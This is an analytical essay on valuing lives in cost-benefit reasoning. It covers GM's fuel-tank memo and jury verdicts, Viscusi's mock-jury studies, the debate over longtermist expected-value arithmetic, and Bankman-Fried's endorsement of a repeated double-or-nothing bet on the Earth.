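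500 × $200,000 ÷ 41 million = $2.44

Ivey rounded this to $2.40 a car and estimated separately that preventing such fires would be worth $2.20 for each new car. He made no recommendation and closed by writing that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life".

On Christmas Eve 1993 a drunk driver ran into the back of a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu in Los Angeles. Patricia Anderson, her four children and a family friend suffered severe burns. Their lawyers argued that GM could have removed the danger by moving the fuel tank farther from the bumper, at a cost of $8.59 a car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. One juror told reporters, "We're just like numbers, I feel, to them."

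GM never paid that amount under a court order. Six weeks after the verdict, the trial judge reduced the punitive part to $1.09 billion. The victims' lawyers offered to accept $300 million if GM recalled similar models, but the company refused and appealed, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *GM Files Appeal of $1.2-Billion Verdict, Calling Trial Unfair*. In July 2003, with the appeal still pending, the two sides settled on undisclosed terms. Although the judge had cut the award, he wrote that GM had placed the tank "in order to maximize profits, to the disregard of public safety", according to Reuters' *GM settles $1.2 billion lawsuit over car fire*.

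Restoring Ivey's caveat would probably not have satisfied the jurors. Some of them told reporters that GM had valued life too lightly, and economists such as Viscusi agree, because $200,000 is close to what courts award a family for lost income, which is a poor measure of what people will pay to avoid being killed. Economists prefer the value of a statistical life, which they often estimate from wages. If workers accept an extra $910 a year for an additional 1 in 10,000 risk of death, then 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death, and that amount is the value of a statistical life.

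Viscusi redid the GM calculation with $7 million a life, 55 deaths and five million new cars a year, and got a benefit of $77 a car. With $200,000 a life, the same inputs give Ivey's $2.20. But Viscusi's $7 million is in 2000 dollars, and consumer prices had nearly quadrupled since 1973. In 1973 dollars it is about $1.8 million, which gives a benefit of about $20 a car. That is still more than twice the $8.59 cost of moving the tank, so a better calculation would have helped the plaintiffs. Moving the tank would have been worthwhile even if it had prevented only half of the deaths.

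### Was it the calculation or the concealment?

The Anderson jurors also had reason to think that GM had hidden the memo. In 1981 Ivey told the company's lawyers that he had written it for Oldsmobile's management, to see how much the division could spend on fuel systems. From 1984 he testified at least 20 times that he couldn't remember why he wrote it, and GM used this testimony to persuade judges that the memo was a private exercise with no bearing on their cases. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM*, plaintiffs had to do without the memo until a Florida judge admitted it, along with the lawyers' notes of what Ivey told them in 1981. Anderson's lawyers used both to portray GM as callous and deceitful. GM says it behaved properly throughout.

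The Seattle Times' *$4.9 Billion Awarded In Exploding Gas Tank Case* (1999) reported that the jury found fraud or malice. Nobody can say how much of the $4.8 billion was for the calculation, how much for concealing it and how much for the burns. One plaintiffs' lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that the memo would have "melted into history" if GM had not fought so hard to suppress it.

The newspaper's account also weakens another of Viscusi's examples. He attributes a $101 million punitive award against GM in 1993, over a teenager's death in a burning pickup truck, partly to Ivey's analysis. But according to the newspaper, plaintiffs could not use the memo at trial until about five years later. If so, the jurors must have learned what GM knew about fuel fires in some other way.

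Viscusi lists ten punitive awards of $100 million or more against car makers, and says that risk analyses figured in five. One of the five was a $250 million award against Chrysler, which had declined to spend 50 cents a vehicle on a stronger door latch. This suggests that juries may punish companies for such analyses, but the other five awards involved no prominent risk analysis. The list also leaves out any trial in which the company's calculation was revealed and the jury awarded little or nothing.

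### Five versions of the same decision

Mock trials avoid some of these problems. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, asked 489 adults eligible for jury service to judge a company that had chosen not to improve a car's electrical system. The change would have cost $40 million, or $400 a car, and prevented ten expected deaths, which comes to $4 million per life saved. Everyone learned that the courts had already awarded victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since changed its designs. They received standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

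In one version the company had done no analysis and thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one. In another it had calculated the benefits using $800,000 for each life, the amount of the court awards, much as Viscusi says Ford had done. In a third it used $3 million, NHTSA's value at the time. That made the ten lives worth $30 million, still less than the $40 million cost, so by the regulator's method the company had made the right decision.

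Viscusi (2002) added versions of the case in a follow-up with 206 more people. In one, a staff engineer had done the analysis but the company had never used it. In another, jurors learned that similar analyses had led to stronger doors and better stability controls, and that the company had rejected this change in favour of others that might save more lives for less money.

| What the company did | Favoured punitive damages | Median award |
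|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis that the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with its usefulness explained | 76% | $1 million |

So a company that wrote down its reasoning paid three to ten times as much as one that did not, unless it gave the jurors a good explanation. The effect was on the size of the awards. An abstract of the discussion-paper version of the 2000 study reports that analyses also made awards more frequent, but Viscusi's later summary reports no change in their likelihood. With 85 per cent already in favour of an award when there was no analysis, there wasn't much room for a rise.

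The second and third rows give the most informative comparison. Both companies knew about the ten deaths, did the same kind of analysis and made the same decision, but the one that valued lives almost four times as highly paid nearly three times as much. Viscusi attributes this to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to move towards a number they have just seen. Jurors who want to make the company care more about safety look for an amount larger than the one it already uses. If the company used $800,000, an award of $3.5 million seems severe, but if it used $3 million, they have to go higher to send the same message.

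Viscusi calls this a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. Jurors may have noticed that the company valued each life at $3 million but had paid only $800,000 in compensation, and may have held it to its own figure. Either way, using the government's higher number didn't help the company with these jurors.

The explanation in the last row brought the median award back to $1 million. The fall in the share favouring punishment, from 85 to 76 per cent, could easily be chance if the groups had about a hundred people each. Besides defending cost-benefit analysis, the explanation told jurors that the money had gone to other safety measures. In Tetlock's terms, this turns a taboo trade-off into a tragic one, with lives on both sides, and jurors may have been responding to that rather than to the defence of cost-benefit analysis. When Viscusi gave mock jurors only model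 instructions designed to produce economically efficient awards, they were unwilling or unable to follow them.

### A bias or a disagreement about blame

Viscusi attributes much of the jurors' anger to hindsight. After an accident, they compare a dead person with a cheap part, but when the company made its choice, there was only a small risk of death in each of many cars. Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, described the problem in an escalator case, writing that the injured passenger appears before the jury as "a person, not a probability".

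Robert MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, accepted Viscusi's results for the sake of argument but doubted that hindsight bias explained them. Hindsight bias is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning that it happened. Demonstrating it requires comparing people who know the outcome with people who don't, and all of Viscusi's mock jurors knew. Viscusi also didn't show that those who read about an analysis thought the accident had been more likely. He varied the company's basis for its decision, so the results might instead reflect a clash between the values of risk analysis and ordinary ideas of justice and blame.

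MacCoun's alternative matters for policy. If jurors are making a mistake, one can argue for moving punitive awards from juries to judges, as Viscusi wanted to. If they think it is worse to let people die knowingly than through carelessness, they are disagreeing with economists about morality, and a judge may well agree with them. (MacCoun himself made the popular error about the Pinto, writing that Ford had rejected an $11 change to each one after a cost-benefit analysis.)

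The experiment's most striking comparison doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of calculation. The company with no analysis did not think the risk significant, while the companies with an analysis expected ten deaths and went ahead. Taylor (1993) explained that under American law, plaintiffs seeking punitive damages over a product's design must prove that the company knew of the harm. A larger award against the company that knew may therefore be what the law intends. A better control would be a company that knew about the ten deaths and decided the change was too expensive, without putting a value on a life. Viscusi's unused analysis comes closest, and it led to an award three times as large as no analysis did, but an employee of that company had also known of the risk.

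People who read a short scenario also differ from a jury that has sat through a trial. MacCoun noted that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals, and that simulations can show that a bias exists but not how large it is in court. However, Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* summarised about twenty mock-jury studies, including Viscusi's, and reported that awards grew larger and more variable when people decided together.

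Richard Lempert's *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* criticized a related study by Hastie and Viscusi, which argued that juries decide punitive damages badly and judges do better. MacCoun cites Lempert's finding that, after allowing for differences in method, their data showed roughly equal hindsight bias in judges and juries. Exxon helped fund the Hastie and Viscusi study, which is a reason to examine its case against juries carefully, but not an argument against the car experiments.

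### Did companies stop writing it down?

Taylor predicted in 1993 that punitive awards might deter companies from doing safety research, because it is harder to prove that a company knew about a danger it never studied. He proposed that courts let companies keep safety test results confidential when plaintiffs seek punitive damages. His prediction was sensible, but it was not evidence that any company had stopped doing safety research.

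Viscusi's best evidence comes from GM's ignition-switch scandal. The switch in several of its small cars could slip out of the "run" position, cutting power and sometimes preventing the airbags from working. GM took years to tell the regulator. Viscusi found no mention of a safety study in the 315-page report GM commissioned on the failure. GM estimated in 2007 that a recall would cost $100 million, but he found no public estimate of the lives it might save. GM had also told staff to avoid words such as "defect", "dangerous" and "safety" in reports. Employees who drove company cars learned not to write that something was "a lawsuit waiting to happen".

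The list of words shows that GM worried about how documents would look to outsiders, and probably to juries, but not that the company had stopped calculating. In the same guidance, GM asked for engineering results and facts, and discouraged "vague nondescriptive words" along with emotional ones, so an engineer who wrote "ten expected deaths" might have broken only the rule against speculation. Viscusi acknowledges that nobody knows whether fear of litigation caused GM's habits. *Pricing Lives for Corporate and Governmental Risk Decisions*, a related article, also says only that the suppression of safety concerns "may be attributable" to what juries did.

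The lack of recent public analyses is also weak evidence that companies have stopped doing them, since GM kept one away from juries for about 15 years. A company may have stopped, moved the analyses into conversations with its lawyers, or become better at hiding them. A researcher would need internal files from before and after the big verdicts, preferably from several companies, to tell which, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

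If GM did stop calculating because of the verdicts, people may have died as a result. By GM's own count, the faulty switches had caused 13 deaths. At $9.1 million each, the value the US Department of Transportation was using when Viscusi wrote in 2015, preventing them would have been worth $118 million, more than the $100 million cost of the recall. By early 2015 the administrator of GM's compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims, which would raise the benefit to $455 million. Viscusi knew these totals only in hindsight, and at the old value of $200,000 a life, preventing even 50 deaths would have been worth only $10 million. A calculation would have favoured the recall only if GM had expected enough deaths and placed a high enough value on each life.

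To encourage such calculations, Viscusi proposed legal protection for companies that follow the government's method and use its value of life. Under his proposal, plaintiffs could not introduce such an analysis as evidence if it showed that a safety measure cost more than it was worth. Ivey's memo would not have qualified, because it valued a life at $200,000. The Department of Transportation still publishes the value it assigns to a life and uses it to decide which safety rules are worthwhile.

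## Longtermist arithmetic about future lives and its critics

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, because so many people may live in it. Longtermists publish their calculations, whereas engineers at Ford and GM wrote theirs for a regulator and for managers. Longtermists weigh lives against other lives, which ought to offend people less than weighing lives against an $11 part. But almost all the lives on one side of the comparison belong to people who don't exist yet and may never exist, and critics accuse longtermists of being ready to sacrifice living people for them.

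### Bostrom's two sums

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He assumed that the Earth will stay habitable for another billion years and that a billion people can live on it at a time. If each of them lives for a hundred years, that gives:

10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 100 years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

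He then asked what it would be worth to cut existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸.

10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

Bostrom calculated that cutting existential risk by 10⁻⁸ would save an expected hundred million lives. Gowers's calculation has the same form but counts only people alive today. Counted his way, Bostrom's cut in risk saves an expected 8.2 billion × 10⁻⁸ = 82 lives, so nearly all of the hundred million depends on counting future people as much as present ones.

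Bostrom's larger sum imagines that our descendants settle other star systems and that most minds run on computers. He estimated that such a future would hold at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. Give that estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, he wrote, and cutting existential risk by one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point (10⁻²⁰) is still worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. That comes to 10²⁰ lives, but his premises give more:

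10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

The published figure is ten billion times too small. Correcting it strengthens his conclusion, but it is odd that an error that large doesn't change the conclusion. In Ford's memo, by contrast, a value of life three and a half times as high would have reversed the answer.

Even the smaller sum assumes that humanity will survive this danger and then last for a billion years. If the chance of catastrophe were instead 10 per cent in this century and in every later one, survivors could expect about ten more centuries. At Bostrom's population of a billion, about 10¹⁰ people would live in them, and cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ would be worth about a hundred lives. Getting to a hundred million requires cutting the risk for the whole of the future, or believing that the risk will fall almost to zero after a dangerous period. The philosopher Derek Parfit held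 something like the second view. He thought that humanity was living through its "most dangerous and decisive period" and would come out of it if people behaved sensibly for a few hundred years.

### What Torres quoted

Émile Torres, a philosopher who had once defended these ideas in a book, attacked them in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021). Torres quoted the larger sum correctly except that Bostrom's figure was 10⁵⁴ years of life, not 10⁵⁴ conscious beings, which is a hundred times too many. Torres concluded that in Bostrom's example the right thing is obviously to sacrifice billions of living people for even tinier reductions in risk.

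Bostrom compared the value of two things without proposing to sacrifice anybody. He offered his maxim, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, as a rule of thumb for people acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and he acknowledged other moral ends. Restoring these qualifications clears him of recommending mass killing, but a strict consequentialist who accepts his arithmetic still has no obvious ground for refusing the sacrifice.

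Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism, illustrated the difficulty with a thought experiment in his book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). The CIA tells the president that an unidentified lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons. Using Bostrom's smaller estimate of the number of future lives, stopping the lunatic saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10 billion lives in expectation, about 120 times the population of Germany.

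A longtermist can answer that the attack might start a war that ends civilisation. If it raises the risk of extinction by more than one in a million, it does more harm than good even by the president's reasoning. This answer is probably correct, and longtermists could give a similar one for most atrocities. But it makes the lives of 83 million Germans depend on an estimate of a few parts in a million, and most people think the president should refuse without waiting for the estimate.

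Torres's most serious criticism, made in the New Statesman, is that longtermism shares two beliefs with utopian movements that turned violent, that the future could have almost limitless value and that ends can justify means. A forum post, *Remarks about longtermism inspired by Torres*, objected that Torres conflates longtermism with techno-utopianism. The objection is fair for Bostrom's smaller estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, which assumes no space travel or digital minds, but that estimate is already large enough for the president's calculation.

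Some of the shorter quotations lost more context than the sums did. Torres quoted Bostrom's remark that cutting existential risk ought to be "priority number one, two, three, and four". Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, pointed out in *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism* that Torres had left out the beginning of the sentence, where Bostrom limited the claim to standard utilitarians. The omission turned a statement of what one moral theory implies into an instruction to everybody. Torres also quoted Bostrom's remark that a collapse of global civilisation from which people could recover would be "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Bostrom had gone on to say of collapse and extinction that "perhaps we should simply view both as unimaginably bad outcomes". With that sentence restored, he no longer sounds indifferent, although he did joke about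 the collapse.

Other quotations left out nothing important. Bostrom described the world wars and the Black Death as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", and Torres, in quoting him, kept the opening clause, which calls such events tragic for the people affected. Bostrom also warned against frittering altruism away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Even Peter Singer, whose writing on global poverty inspired many effective altruists, called this harsh language for giving to the poor. Readers can understand Bostrom's argument that altruism is scarce and should go where it does the most good, and still dislike it.

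Torres answered Balwit's reply line by line, in a response that appears in *a harmful idea* on the forum LessWrong, and said that she had got almost everything wrong. In *Against longtermism*, an essay for the magazine Aeon, Torres had called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Bostrom continued to publish his calculations, most recently in a 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence.

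### Lives in rich and poor countries

The passage that is hardest to defend comes from Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis at Rutgers University, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. Beckstead argued that good deeds have "ripple effects". Curing a child's blindness frees the parents' time and makes the child a more productive worker, whose work helps others. If the ripples go on for long enough, they may matter more than the benefit to the child. Beckstead thought this could lead to surprising conclusions. He had come to see reducing suffering on factory farms as less important, compared with other things, than he once had, because it does little to shape the far future.

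His other example compared saving lives in rich and poor countries. Rich countries innovate more, he wrote, and their workers produce more, so saving lives there may have larger ripple effects. By ordinary humanitarian standards, saving a life is about equally important in either place. But it now seemed more plausible to him that "saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

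Torres quoted this passage almost in full, including the last clause, so the quotation itself was fair. But readers lacked context from elsewhere in the thesis, where Beckstead had said that by "important" he meant only the consequences for the world in general, that he was leaving aside justice and special obligations, and that he didn't have great confidence in his main thesis. Torres introduced the passage as a claim that we should "care more about people in rich countries", which makes a guess about side effects sound like a judgement of what people deserve.

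The words "other things being equal" also matter more than a reader is likely to notice, because the cost of saving a life varies greatly between countries. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) uses an estimate of about $4,000 for saving a life with bednets in malarial regions. If saving a life in a rich country costs a hundred times as much, the ripple effects there would have to be a hundred times as large before a donor should prefer it. Beckstead did not claim that they are, and his sentence gives donors no reason to stop buying bednets.

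Still, Torres pointed out that many countries are poor partly because of colonialism and exploitation, and a ranking that gives their citizens' lives less weight for being poor adds to the injustice. Beckstead set questions of justice aside, which helps to defend him against the charge of callousness but doesn't answer the objection that using such a ranking would be unjust. The students in Tetlock's insurance experiment likewise objected to the use of the figures, not to the figures themselves. Beckstead does not seem to have suffered professionally. In 2022 he was running the FTX Future Fund, through which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried paid for longtermist projects.

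### Ways to reject the sum

Philosophers have criticized the arithmetic on several grounds without accusing anyone of bad motives. Some hold a person-affecting view, which counts benefits and harms to existing people and gives no weight to creating new ones. They can accept all of Bostrom's probabilities and still value his cut in risk at 82 lives. Beckstead thought such views "face extreme difficulties" and spent a chapter arguing against them. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, two philosophers who worked at Oxford, give climate change as an example. Most of the people global warming will hurt are not yet born, and any climate policy will also change which people are born, so someone who gives those future people no weight has trouble explaining why governments should act.

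Other philosophers refuse to add up tiny benefits to huge numbers of people. Money spent on preventing extinction slightly improves the prospects of each future person, while a bednet may save a particular child. Karri Heikkinen argued that this refusal conflicts deeply with strong longtermism, the claim that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our actions, and that longtermists should therefore argue against it rather than try to accommodate it. Greaves and MacAskill did so, arguing that a Briton who enlisted in the Second World War gave each of his compatriots only a tiny benefit but may still have had a duty to fight. They conceded in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up a chance to save many identified people.

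A third problem is guesswork. Greaves and MacAskill thought that spending $1 billion carefully on AI safety would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe. The number of lives this saves for each $100 depends enormously on the inputs:

| Expected future lives | Chance that $1 billion averts catastrophe | Expected lives saved per $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 1 trillion |
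| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |
| Bednets, for comparison | | 0.025 |

Torres quoted the trillion figure, which sounds absurd, but 100 lives would have made the same case, since it is still 4,000 times better than bednets. Greaves and MacAskill called the assumptions in the third row unreasonable but admitted that the issue is contentious, and they had no record of past extinctions that could settle it. Greaves and Tarsney have since argued in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard argument, which rests on existential risk, supports only a minimal form of longtermism.

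The objection that troubles longtermists themselves concerns gambles that offer a tiny probability of vast value. Greaves and MacAskill describe a choice between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million lives in expectation, but anyone who takes it will almost certainly save no one and let the thousand die. Philosophers call it fanaticism to prefer such gambles no matter how small the probability.

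Preferring a tiny chance of saving vastly many lives to the certainty of saving a thousand is harder to avoid than it looks. Many people who could save a thousand lives for certain would instead take a 99 per cent chance of saving ten thousand. Suppose each further offer gives them 99 per cent of their previous chance of saving ten times as many people. After about 2,750 offers the chance is down to one in a trillion, and someone who accepted every time has given up a thousand certain lives for that chance. To avoid this, he has to refuse at some step and say that no prize, however large, could make up for a 1 per cent fall in his chances. Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that refusing leads to other implausible results, including extreme aversion to risk. Beckstead had admitted in his thesis that he had no solution, and he advised people to keep using their inconsistent principles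 but to "use them tastefully".

Greaves and MacAskill answered that the probabilities aren't that small for a society as a whole. People sensibly wear helmets against the one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 35-mile bicycle ride, and 1 in 100,000 is ten times larger. They were less sure about individuals. If $10 billion cuts the risk by 1 in 100,000, they wrote, a $10,000 donation cuts it by one in ten billion. (The correct figure is one in a hundred billion, but this slip, like Bostrom's, doesn't affect the argument.) The defence works less well for Bostrom. His smaller calculation uses a cut in risk a hundred times smaller than the cyclist's risk, and his larger one uses a figure with no everyday counterpart.

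### How other people judge extinction

Bostrom's calculations imply that extinction would be far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) tested whether the public agrees, using a thought experiment adapted from Parfit with three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. Most participants ranked these in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said whether the difference between the first two outcomes was greater than the difference between the last two.

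By Bostrom's smaller estimate, the second difference is more than a million times as large as the first, provided that the survivors of the lesser disaster recover. The first is about 6.6 billion lives, and the second is 1.6 billion plus 10¹⁶ future lives. The table gives the share of participants who thought the second difference was greater.

| Version of the question | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% |
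| Zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| Sterilisation instead of death | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity, if it survives, reaches a utopia | 77% | 67% |

Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the future. That explains why fewer people do so when the victims are zebras, though in the American sample, having the catastrophe sterilise people instead of killing them made no statistically significant difference. Among Oxford students, 37 per cent judged extinction uniquely bad without a prompt, and 77 per cent did when told that humanity's future would be a utopia if it survived. People who work on reducing existential risk consistently thought extinction uniquely bad.

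A newspaper reader who sees a longtermist's conclusion without being told how large the future could be is therefore likely to reject it, and adding that premise would persuade some readers but far from all. Even the participants who agreed were accepting little, because they only compared outcomes and had nothing to give up, and the utopia version promised them a wonderful future that Bostrom could offer only as a possibility.

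In a separate study of 183 Americans, participants were lukewarm about the idea that adding a happy person makes the world better, averaging 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 7. But they strongly agreed that people should prevent human extinction (6.0), and rated funding such work as more important than funding areas such as education and health care (5.4, where 4 meant equally important). Longtermists could apparently win support for much of what they want without mentioning 10¹⁶ lives, and Torres thinks they have deliberately tried to do so.

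### The sentence about the first hundred years

The introduction to the September 2019 version of Greaves and MacAskill's *The Case for Strong Longtermism* was easy to criticize. They wrote that when evaluating actions, we can "in the first instance often simply ignore" effects in the first 100, or even 1,000, years, and that short-run effects would be "little more than tie-breakers". *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”* reproduces an abstract that made the same point.

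In a 2020 blog post, *against longtermism*, Vaden Masrani summarised this as the view that one should simply ignore the short-term consequences of one's actions. He printed the full passage underneath, but his summary leaves out "in the first instance" and "often". Greaves and MacAskill were describing a shortcut, in which you first find the options that are best for the far future and then use short-run effects to choose among them. Most of Masrani's objection still applies after this correction, because under this method a famine next year matters only when two options are about equally good for the far future.

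In June 2021 Greaves and MacAskill published a revised version. They cut the sentence from the introduction, and in the definitions they make the milder claim that, where their thesis holds, one can find near-best options by "focussing in the first instance only on far-future effects". A month later Torres quoted the old sentence in Current Affairs without telling readers that it had been removed, although the same article uses figures from the new version.

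| | September 2019 | June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the thesis applies | "A wide class of decision situations" | The most important decisions people face today |
| Benefits in the near future | Tie-breakers | Far smaller than far-future benefits, but not small in absolute terms |
| Expected future lives | At least 10¹⁵ | Scenarios from 10¹⁴ to 10⁴⁵, some with digital minds |
| Weakest point in the case | Difficulty of affecting the far future | Guesswork, ignorance of long-run effects, tiny probabilities |

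Greaves and MacAskill may have revised their paper simply because it was badly worded. *The case for strong longtermism: June 2021 update*, a reader's comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, found that the new definition did much the same job more precisely, and that the two philosophers seemed a little less confident. But they removed the paper's plainest sentence after critics had used it against them, and the milder wording permits the same shortcut in language that fewer people will quote. Nothing they published shows which reason prompted the changes. On balance the revision looks honest, because they also added the parts of the theory that the public finds strangest, including 10⁴⁵ digital lives in the Milky Way, and someone trying to hide the view would have left those out.

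### A key priority, or the key priority

The evidence that longtermists deliberately softened their claims is stronger outside the academic papers. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), written for the general public, MacAskill argued that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time, which leaves room for others. Torres (2022), in the Salon article *Selling "longtermism"*, traced this wording to a 2019 forum post. In it, MacAskill compared a weak definition, on which longtermists are particularly concerned that the long run goes well, with a strong one, on which this is the thing we should be most concerned about. He thought the strong definition was probably right, but he recommended the weak one because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public", including policymakers, and because "we'd achieve most of what we want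 to achieve" if people accepted it.

So Torres is right that public appeal influenced the definition, but it is less clear whether the result conceals anything. MacAskill explained his choice on a public forum, and longtermists still state the strong thesis in print. Forethought, the research organisation where he works, defines it openly in *Beyond Existential Risk*. The publisher's description of Greaves, Thorstad and Barrett's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) uses the phrase "one of the key moral priorities of our time", but the book, which is free to download, includes *The Case for Strong Longtermism* as a chapter. Arguing from the weakest premise that supports your conclusion is also good practice. But "a key moral priority" is too vague to show how much a government should give up for the far future, so a finance minister could accept it and move 1 per cent of the budget.

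Torres also accused MacAskill of leaving digital people out of the book because they would sound "too crazy-weird", a phrase from a Reddit user who had asked him about them. MacAskill told the user that he had wanted to discuss digital people but ran out of space, and linked to a paper Bostrom co-wrote on the subject. Torres called the accusation a guess, and it is still unconfirmed. MacAskill has since criticised what he calls a "PR mentality" among effective altruists.

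Torres was also suspicious of the numbers longtermists did publish. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six in *The Precipice* (2020). Torres suggested that Ord chose the odds of Russian roulette because they were memorable, and alarming enough to raise money without making people despair, but offered no evidence of Ord's motives. If both omitting and publishing numbers count as marketing, it is hard to see what a longtermist could write to rebut the charge.

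Other critics care less about the wording, and restoring omitted text to a quotation would not answer them. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Alice Crary (2023) agreed with those who fault longtermists for flattering rich donors and not asking where the money came from, but called this criticism "desperately incomplete".

Nobody seems to have measured how the quotations, or the softer definition, affected public opinion. The only rough indication is the movement's funding. By Torres's own figure, effective altruists had $46.1 billion in committed funding in September 2022, more than a year after the Current Affairs article, so if the criticism had driven away large donors, the effect was not yet visible.

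## Sam Bankman-Fried's double-or-nothing bet on the Earth

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and the trading firm Alameda Research, was one of the movement's large donors and said he was making money to give it away. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a jury found him guilty of taking about $8 billion from its customers, as The Ringer's *The Philosophy of SBF* (2026) recounts. Ten months before the collapse, he told an interviewer that he would risk the destruction of the Earth for a slightly better than even chance of doubling it.

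### What he told Cowen

The economist Tyler Cowen recorded an interview with Bankman-Fried on 6 January 2022 for his popular podcast, Conversations with Tyler. In the transcript, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure follower of Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. Cowen asked whether such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare, which means caring only about its expected total and not how widely the results might vary. "Yes, that I feel very strongly about," Bankman-Fried said.

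Cowen then proposed a game with a 51 per cent chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49 per cent chance that everything disappears. He asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried accepted, with the caveat that the two Earths must be in universes that can't interact. Otherwise people might have settled the second planet eventually anyway, and the copy would not double the value. Cowen told him to hold that constant. Bankman-Fried started to raise another caveat, about how anyone could know that the offer was real, but dismissed it with "Blah, blah, blah, whatever" and agreed to take the pure hypothetical.

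Cowen asked whether playing repeatedly wouldn't end in nonexistence, referring to the St. Petersburg paradox, an old puzzle about gambling. Bankman-Fried replied that it wouldn't necessarily: "Maybe you St. Petersburg paradox into an enormously valuable existence."

When asked whether utilitarianism had any implications he could not accept, Bankman-Fried declined to name one. He did concede that the mathematics works only while the numbers are finite. If infinite happiness is possible, adding and comparing outcomes stops making sense, and he knew of nobody who had thought about this and found a satisfying answer. He called it "a relevant unknown" but did not take back his answer about the game.

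### The arithmetic of playing on

If one Earth counts as 1, a single round is worth 0.51 × 2 + 0.49 × 0 = 1.02. Someone whose value function is linear, so that two Earths are exactly twice as good as one, accepts because 1.02 is more than 1. If he wins, he has two Earths and the next round is worth 2.04, so he accepts again.

| Rounds | Earths if he wins them all | Chance of winning them all | Expected Earths |
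|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.0012 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 1.27 × 10³⁰ | 5.7 × 10⁻³⁰ | 7.24 |

After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 Earths. Because a single loss kills everyone, all of that value comes from winning every round, which has a chance of about 0.12 per cent, or 1 in 840.

The linear player also has no good place to stop, because playing one more round always has a higher expected value than stopping. But if he takes the better option every time, he never stops and is certain to lose eventually. That plan has an expected value of zero, which is worse than refusing to play.

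In the St. Petersburg paradox, which Nicolas Bernoulli proposed in 1713, a fair coin determines the prize. The player has a 50 per cent chance of winning $2, a 25 per cent chance of $4, a 12.5 per cent chance of $8 and so on. Each possibility adds a dollar to the expected value, so the total is infinite, yet hardly anyone would pay a large sum to play. In Cowen's game the player can also lose everything, but in both games the expected value depends on outcomes that almost never happen.

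In *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, her response to the FTX scandal, the writer Sarah Constantin argued that someone who keeps taking double-or-nothing bets is betting on scenarios with a probability of literally zero. A reader pointed out that an outcome with zero probability adds nothing to an expected value. After any finite number of rounds, the winning run still has a tiny probability, and the prize is large enough to make up for it. Constantin's practical point still holds, because the player is almost certain to be ruined.

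### Reasons to refuse

Anyone who thinks two Earths are less than 1.96 times as good as one should refuse the first round, since 0.51 × 1.96 is almost exactly 1. Bankman-Fried's caveat that the two Earths must be in separate universes therefore matters, because if there is more than about a 4 per cent chance that people would have settled the second planet anyway, he should refuse by his own rule. The caveat he waved away, about how anyone could know the bet was as described, matters just as much. The bet is worth taking only if the true chance of winning is above 50 per cent, and nobody can estimate the odds of an unprecedented gamble to within one percentage point.

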